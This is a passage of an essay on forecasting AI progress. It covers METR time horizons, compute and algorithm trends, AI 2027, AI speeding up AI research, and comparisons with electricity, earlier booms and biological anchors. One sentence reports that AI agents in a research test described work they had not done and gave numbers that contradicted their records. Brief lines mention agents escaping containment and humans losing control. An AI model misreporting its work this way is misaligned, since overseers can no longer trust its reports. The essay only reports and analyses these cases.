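METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, so choosing one over the other should change the level of the trend but not its slope. The rates have been similar over several years, but from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 the 50% horizon grew 2.4-fold and the 80% horizon only 1.4-fold. The ranges around these figures are wide enough that the difference could be noise.

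METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, and very short ones. For example, extending the fitted curve for Opus 4.6 gives a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simple explanation for the drop, that an AI system has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. The 80% horizon would then be about a third of the 50% horizon, but for Opus 4.6 it is a tenth. A system that always succeeds at some long tasks and always fails at certain short ones would produce a gap like this.

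### Tasks unlike ordinary work

METR's tasks have clear instructions, are scored automatically, and require no knowledge of earlier conversations or a company's existing code. METR compares them to work given to a new employee or a freelancer. It found that AI systems did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running a test. It also found exponential growth in several other fields, though from very different starting points.

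Data from inside AI companies strengthen this objection. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used figures on the tasks that employees of OpenAI and Google give their models. At 80% success, the horizon was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates for the same models based on METR's trend were 33 and 41 times as long, or roughly nine and six hours. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implied, which would mean that the slope differs as well as the level.

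Four months is a short period for judging a slope. The comparison also uses horizons that Naam converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score, rather than horizons measured by METR. Impossible tasks, which Naam discusses in an addendum, further complicate the comparison. If a fifth of the tasks that employees hand over are impossible, no system can have an 80% horizon above zero. Even so, the data are good evidence that a one-week horizon doesn't mean a system can do a week of an employee's job.

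### Computing power and algorithms

Forecasters can also extrapolate trends in the inputs to AI. Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Better algorithms let developers get the same performance from less computing. Ho and colleagues estimated this gain at about sixfold a year in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025).

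The two multiply. If C is the computing power available and A is the efficiency of the algorithms, effective computing power is

E = C × A.

C grows 2.5-fold a year and A sixfold, so E grows 15-fold. Over two years, E grows 225-fold, with the chips alone contributing a factor of 6.25. This is a rough illustration, because companies use many of those chips to run finished models instead of training new ones.

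AI progress sped up after 2023, although someone who looked only at chips would have expected it to slow. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Epoch AI notes that developers turned at roughly the same time to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for correct answers.

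A forecast based on computing alone also wrongly attributes gains from algorithms to chips. Suppose a score rises by one point for each tenfold increase in E, or about 1.2 points a year at the rates above. A forecaster who ignores algorithms will attribute all 1.2 points to the 2.5-fold increase in chips, and will predict no progress if the supply of chips stops growing. But if algorithms kept improving sixfold a year, the score would still rise by 0.8 points a year.

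In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published in December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that recent gains had come mainly from better algorithms. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outsiders had typically guessed too high. Forecasters who relied on those guesses therefore overestimated both how much computing the models used and how much it contributed to progress.

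But the two inputs aren't independent, because researchers need chips to test new algorithms. Kaplan still called computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Some algorithmic gains may also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January 2026 revision, argued that horizons were growing tenfold a year because developers were rapidly moving computing power into reinforcement learning. A company that uses 1% of its computing power for this can increase the amount fiftyfold by raising the share to 50%, but can then at most double it again without buying more chips. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. A doubling time of 3.6 months is tenfold growth a year, so there was no sign of a slowdown by November 2026.

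### Turning a trend into a date

In April 2025 Kokotajlo and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over programming and then AI research, and becomes superhuman by the end of 2027. Forecasters who use models of this kind take the current time horizon, choose the horizon at which AI could replace a company's researchers, and count the doublings in between. They then allow for AI speeding up its own development.

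Each choice changes the forecast date. The table shows dates for three thresholds, starting from 40 hours in September 2026. In the last column, the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Horizon needed | Doubling every 7 months | Every 3.6 months | Each doubling 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | November 2027 | April 2027 | April 2027 |
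| One working year (2,000 hours) | December 2029 | May 2028 | January 2028 |
| Ten working years | December 2031 | May 2029 | July 2028 |

If doubling times keep shrinking, the time horizon grows hyperbolically and becomes infinite after 36 months, in September 2029. Nobody knows which threshold is right. Even an infinite horizon on METR's tasks would not guarantee that a system could do research that automatic tests cannot grade.

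Early AI progress was slower than *AI 2027* predicted. *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a discussion thread, compared the scenario's predictions with results from August 2025. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in real software, by the end of that month, but the best system had scored 75%. The best score was about 64% when the scenario appeared, so the gain was roughly half of what it predicted. The scenario's accelerating curve also put the 80% horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that AI can complete with 80% success, at four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5.2, released that December, reached 66 minutes.

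Short runs of data can mislead much more than this. *Over eight months of progress in two* examined what would follow if horizons had begun doubling every month with Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in spring 2026. Seven more doublings from an estimated 87 hours would give 11,136 hours by the end of the year, or more than five years of full-time work. With the same doubling time, the AI Futures Model, a successor to the model behind *AI 2027*, predicted that AI would be able to automate all AI research by January 2027. The essay warned that the pace might change, and the horizon reported in November was about 40 hours. Both the starting point and the rate depended on measurements above METR's 16-hour limit.

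By late 2026, people disagreed about whether *AI 2027* had predicted progress that was too fast or too slow. Naam thought it overstated, by a factor of more than 100, the length of real tasks that AI could do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought events were several months ahead of it because AI was already speeding up AI research. Both could be right, since a company can benefit greatly from AI systems that need frequent checking.

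### AI that helps to build AI

All these trends began when people did almost all the research. AI companies have started to measure how much of it machines now do. Good's intelligence explosion depends on machines taking over this work.

According to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), Anthropic's engineers were each contributing over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

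Two data points can support almost any forecast. If the share went from 1% to 26% in six months and kept rising in a straight line, it would reach 51% by February 2027. On an S-curve with a ceiling of 100%, it would reach 92% by the same date.

The share of work that AI does is also different from the speed of progress. To estimate the speed, METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast as before.

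Other reasonable analyses of the data gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers also cannot check the reasoning. Mowshowitz adds that the acceleration is clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included, so a forecaster who follows only public models may be late to notice a change of pace.

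### Acceleration or bottlenecks

Suppose AI takes over a share f of research work and does it s times as fast, while the rest takes as long as before. Research as a whole then speeds up by a factor of

1/((1 − f) + f/s).

If f is 26%, the factor cannot exceed 1.35, even if AI does its share instantly. METR's figures imply a larger effect, so if they are right, AI must also be speeding up much of the work that people still lead.

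People who expect further acceleration can argue that the last tasks to be automated bring the largest gains. With instant AI, the speedup is limited to 2 when f is 50%, 10 when it is 90% and 100 when it is 99%. Better AI would also automate those last tasks sooner. METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, although Anthropic also removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

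The same formula supports the opposite view if some of the work is hard to automate, and experiments are the obvious candidate. A thousand AI researchers can propose a thousand times as many training runs, but each run needs chips, and the supply of chips is growing only 2.5-fold a year. AI might get round this by choosing better experiments or learning from smaller ones. So far, however, code per engineer has risen 45-fold while the pace of progress has risen at most threefold. Much of that code may be of little use, and writing code was probably never the main constraint.

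Work that is hard to check may be a longer-lasting obstacle. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, which helps explain the AI proofs of 2026. It is harder to use for choosing a research direction, where it may take years to learn whether the choice was good. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI tests for its own use, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

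Models are improving at this kind of work too. A year earlier, METR had rated every model "clearly below the bar" at designing tests, and Faisal reports that it now rates Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". But METR has only a few such tasks, and its researcher Matt Putz calls them "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". Forecasters therefore have no doubling time for research judgement, which may determine how far AI can speed up its own development.

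## Rival comparisons for AI

Since nobody has a measured trend for research judgement, forecasters often compare AI with something whose history they already know. They risk playing "reference class tennis", in which each side picks the comparison that suits its own forecast. But people also use these comparisons to answer different questions:

| Comparison | Main question |
|---|---|
| Electricity and the internet | How fast will AI spread? |
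| The agricultural and industrial revolutions | How large could its effects be? |
| A more intelligent species | Who would be in control? |
| Earlier AI booms | Should we believe predictions of AGI? |
| Brains and evolution | When will there be enough computing power for AGI? |
| AI's progress in mathematics | When will AI take over AI research? |

### Electricity and the internet

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with general-purpose technologies, which are useful in most industries. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. The change is slow because companies have to build products with new methods, people have to start using those products, and organisations have to change how they work.

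Electric power was slow to help factories because owners first had to change the layout of their buildings. New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but businesses had gained little efficiency from electricity by 1900. According to History News Network, a steam-powered factory had several floors built around one huge engine, which drove all the machines by belts. Owners at first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the layout, and productivity barely improved. The large gains came after they rearranged the factory to suit the flow of work.

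Narayanan sees a similar delay with AI. In a presentation to the World Bank, he cited *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* by Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), who estimated that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of all working hours. They estimated that this use raised labour productivity by 0.125–0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI made those hours 25% more productive. People use AI much more now, but the distinction between having a tool and reorganising work around it still matters.

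This forecast could hold even if AI progress doesn't slow down. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of the forecast. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly. Their example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years.

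The biggest difference is that electric motors could not redesign the factories they powered, whereas AI might do much of the work of adapting a business to AI, and might also improve itself. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project expects recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, to begin within two to ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a better design would not remove outside obstacles such as regulation, but they concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if such a loop occurs. Their argument is strong for hospitals but weaker for AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research without waiting for anyone else to adopt it.

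### The agricultural and industrial revolutions

Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, considers the objection that the world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for two centuries and doesn't change as fast as transformative AI would require. He finds this reasonable, especially as a reason to doubt forecasts for 2036 or earlier. He replies by citing the long-run acceleration that Roodman modelled, which would make growth explosive between 2043 and 2065 if it resumed. He uses this projection to argue that such a change would not be absurd, rather than as his main forecast of its timing.

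Karnofsky also considers a much less favourable reference class, all the centuries of human history. If humans have existed for 500 to 50,000 centuries and will last about as long again, any particular century has between a 1 in 100,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most important. Karnofsky put the chance for this century at 15–30%. He argues that most past centuries are poor comparisons, because populations were tiny and technology hardly improved. If there is a 10% chance that humanity will found a lasting, galaxy-wide civilisation in the next 100 centuries, the chance that it happens in any one of them is 1 in 1,000. That is still less than a hundredth of his own estimate, so he has to make up the difference with evidence about the present.

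The industrial revolution probably had no single cause, as Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone argue. Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) point out in *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* that farming, transport, law and finance changed at about the same time, and that people moved to cities. Similarly, very intelligent machines may be only one of the changes needed for another such revolution.

### A more intelligent species

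Vinge compared superhuman machines with humans, whose intelligence let them overtake other animals. Anyone who accepts the comparison should expect people to lose control if machines become much more intelligent than humans. The comparison doesn't indicate when this would happen, and there might be little warning. Karnofsky describes a possible course in which AI matches the hardest thinking that insects can do, then mice, then monkeys, then humans. On that course, we might see few signs that AI could do science until it had almost reached the human level.

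People disagree about whether AIs would be more like "descendants or invaders", which Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, discussed in November 2026 in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Other species did not evolve to suit us, but people choose how to train AI, and today's systems mostly seem friendly. It is unclear whether they would stay friendly once they far outnumbered and outthought us.

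Narayanan and Kapoor reject the comparison for another reason. They argue that people owe their abilities mainly to tools, and that AI is one of those tools. A hunter tens of thousands of years ago had much the same brain as a modern election analyst, but could not have predicted an election. If better AI also makes people more capable, the gap between people and AI may stay small. They therefore predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained teams of people using simple software at forecasting elections and other geopolitical events.

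The writer Scott Alexander, quoted in AI as Normal Technology, replied that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think they are close to the limit of forecasting accuracy. The argument about tools also works only while a person with the tool does better than the tool alone. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this is no longer true of chess, but they think few real-world tasks are like chess.

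### Earlier AI booms

Many people have heard before that human-level AI was close, and expect the latest predictions to fail too. Karnofsky thinks they exaggerate how common such predictions have been. Optimism peaked between 1956 and 1973, and few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility after that. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about "expert systems", commercial programs for narrow tasks.

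That leaves one close precedent, or two if we count the 1980s. Laplace's rule gives the next boom a one-in-three chance of success after one failure and a one-in-four chance after two. Those figures are only illustrations, but they show that one or two failures prove little.

A more recent failed prediction was about jobs. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously surpass them. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, now uses more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, but has 55% more radiologists than when Hinton spoke. Hinton has since withdrawn the prediction. Because the hospital did adopt AI, the case is stronger evidence against forecasts that AI will quickly replace workers than against forecasts that AI will improve.

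The current boom also differs from earlier ones in what AI has achieved. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) recalls that sceptical colleagues used to say they would start to worry about AI taking over the world when AI agents broke out of containment and AI solved major mathematical problems, even the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. Both have now happened. People who cite the failures of the 1960s need to explain why this difference doesn't matter.

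### Brains and evolution

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra tried to forecast AGI by comparing computers with living things. Scott Alexander's review, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), explains the method. GPT-3, the most advanced AI system of 2020, took about 10²³ calculations to train. Cotra made several guesses, called "biological anchors", about how many calculations it would take to train AGI. Some were based on the computing power of a human brain, with different assumptions about how far ahead the system would have to plan. Another was based on the number of calculations in every animal brain throughout evolution, almost all of them in tiny worms called nematodes.

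Cotra took a weighted average of these anchors, then estimated how fast computing power and algorithms would improve. If effective computing power has to grow by a factor of G and grows by a factor of g each year, the number of years needed is

log G / log g.

Alexander describes the gap as about 12 factors of ten. The table applies the formula to that gap, starting from 2020.

| Assumption | Yearly growth | Gap closes |
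|---|---|---|
| Cotra's forecast | 3.6-fold | 2042 |
| Same, but with algorithms improving threefold a year | 8.3-fold | 2033 |
| Epoch AI's later figures | 10.7-fold | 2032 |

Cotra's own median was in the early 2050s, partly because she expected growth in spending to slow down. Her largest error was about algorithms. She expected their efficiency to grow by about 30% a year, but it tripled each year. Her main source was a study of image recognition, in which the computing needed for a fixed result had halved every 16 months. She lowered this rate of improvement, about 68% a year, because AGI seemed likely to be harder to optimise for. Later research found much faster progress on difficult tasks than on easy ones. Cotra had said that she spent less time on this estimate than on any other main part of the model.

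Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that the whole biological anchors method was unsound. He distrusted the anchors and expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. Similarly, nobody could build an aeroplane in 1900, but people could by 1920 because they had learned how. The strongest objection to biological anchors is that a machine need not think by the same method as a brain, so it may need far more or far less computation.

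According to Astral Codex Ten, no such new approach had appeared by early 2026. But Yudkowsky had also argued that AGI would probably come before the 2050s, because either existing methods would succeed sooner or researchers would find better ones. Evidence since then supports Yudkowsky on the date and Cotra on the method. When John Crox put newer growth figures into Davidson's 2023 update of Cotra's model, the forecast moved from 2043 to 2030.

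Averaging the anchors roughly cancels out the highest and lowest, and using only the most plausible one would barely change the result. But every anchor relied on the same estimate of algorithmic progress, so averaging could not reduce any error in that estimate. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of 2026. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, had warned that the model was overconfident because it used single values for uncertain growth rates.

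### From mathematics to AI research

The newest comparison comes from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He once told the Limitless Podcast that there was a 60% chance of AGI by 2040. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Patel's main reason is AI's rapid improvement at mathematics. In 2023 a leading model could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 OpenAI's system solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel thinks AI research, like mathematics, contains many well-defined problems whose answers a computer can check. For example, developers can measure how well a newly trained model predicts text it has not seen.

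He argues that this kind of problem-solving is even more valuable in AI research than in mathematics, because mathematicians want to understand why something is true, while AI companies mainly want a method that works. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas told Patel that people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier. On this view, persistent machines that combine existing ideas could make many similar advances.

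The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities. Another critic, Cindy Wu, argues that the hard part of AI research is deciding what to measure, since a system can improve its score on a badly chosen measure without becoming more useful. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, suggests broad measures such as how fast a system masters an unfamiliar video game. Such tests are harder to pass with a trick, but researchers still have to work out which small experiments will lead to a better score.

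The two fields also differ in the resources needed to check an answer. A computer can check a formal proof with little computing power, but testing a new training method takes chips and time, and a method that helps a small model may not help a large one.

Direct tests suggest that AI cannot yet do all of AI R&D. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked AI agents to find a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The test covered only one technique, so the result is preliminary.

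*Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) tested AI agents on research in several sciences. Nine agents each wrote 15 follow-up papers in directions that scientists at American national laboratories had proposed. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions the scientists had set, and 114 failed an integrity check, mostly because they described work the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted its records.

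AI agents do better on shorter tasks. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, OpenAI reported that its agents could complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but they failed 75% of complex coding tasks for running models.

These results are strong evidence that AI can't yet replace AI researchers, but weaker evidence against Patel's forecast. In 2024, AI could barely solve any problems from a high-school mathematics competition, and it has improved quickly since. However, Patel is comparing AI research with mathematics, one of the fields in which AI has improved fastest. He acknowledges that GPT-6 still can't do the work of his video editor, and someone who extrapolated from video editing would expect slower progress.

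Erdil gave a longer timeline in the debate of 27 November 2026. He put the chance of a software-driven explosion in AI abilities within three years at 10–20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil doubts that AI researchers could keep making enormous gains from a roughly fixed supply of chips and data. His median date for the automation of all work is 2040. Still, he and Kokotajlo agreed that a 20% chance was high enough for society to need a serious plan.

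### Forecasts of different events

Patel and Erdil disagree about nearly the same event, so at least one of them must be badly wrong about how likely it is. Patel and Kapoor need not disagree in the same way. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI will be able to do almost all office work within ten years. If it can, suppose there is a 20% chance that most firms will have reorganised around it by the end of that period. The chance of both is

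0.5 × 0.2 = 10%.

One forecaster could announce 50% and another 10%, and they would agree completely.

In a joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with Kokotajlo and two of his colleagues that AI would behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrived. The statement defines this as AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply. Both sides also agreed that the comparison with electricity would fail if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within a decade. The three forecasters on Kokotajlo's side gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI, while Narayanan and Kapoor did not expect it any time soon.

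Both sides also expected that AI would still be unable to make scientific discoveries independently in early 2029. Within a year of this forecast, AI systems were proving famous conjectures, so it was already wrong if mathematics counts as science.

### Combining several comparisons

When several comparisons do concern the same event, a forecaster can combine their probabilities instead of choosing one. Suppose three reference classes give AGI a 2%, 10% and 50% chance of arriving within ten years. The plain average is

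(2% + 10% + 50%)/3 ≈ 21%.

Another method is to average the odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so the three classes give odds of 0.0204, 0.111 and 1. Their geometric mean is the cube root of their product:

(0.0204 × 0.111 × 1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.131.

Converting this back to a probability gives 0.131/1.131, or about 12%.

The plain average is correct if exactly one class is the right guide and each is equally likely to be that one. The geometric mean of the odds makes more sense if all three are rough measurements of the same probability, and each is as likely to double the true odds as to halve them. It is much more sensitive to very low estimates, so it is risky to use when the lowest figure may be unreliable. If the first class gave 0.02% instead of 2%, the plain average would fall only to 20%, but the geometric mean would fall below 3%.

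Both methods can give some classes more weight than others, and evidence about causes is a good reason to do so. Suppose the 2% comes from earlier AI booms and the 50% from AI's progress in mathematics, and a forecaster then learns that AI is speeding up AI research. The forecaster judges this evidence twice as likely if the middle comparison is the right guide as if the boom comparison is, and five times as likely if the mathematics comparison is. For the plain average, Bayes's rule (the standard rule for revising probabilities) changes the weights from equal shares to 1/8, 2/8 and 5/8. The table also applies these weights to the odds, where they are a judgement of relevance and don't follow from Bayes's rule.

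| Evidence | Weights for 2%, 10% and 50% | Plain average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 21% | 12% |
| AI speeds up research | 1/8, 2/8, 5/8 | 34% | 26% |
| Experiments prove a lasting bottleneck | 5/8, 2/8, 1/8 | 10% | 5% |

The last row assumes evidence of the same strength in the opposite direction. In both cases the forecaster has to estimate how likely the evidence would be under each comparison, which requires a view about what drives AI progress. They also have to avoid counting evidence twice. If they gave the mathematics comparison a third of the weight because AI was already speeding up research, they can't use the same fact to raise that weight to five-eighths.
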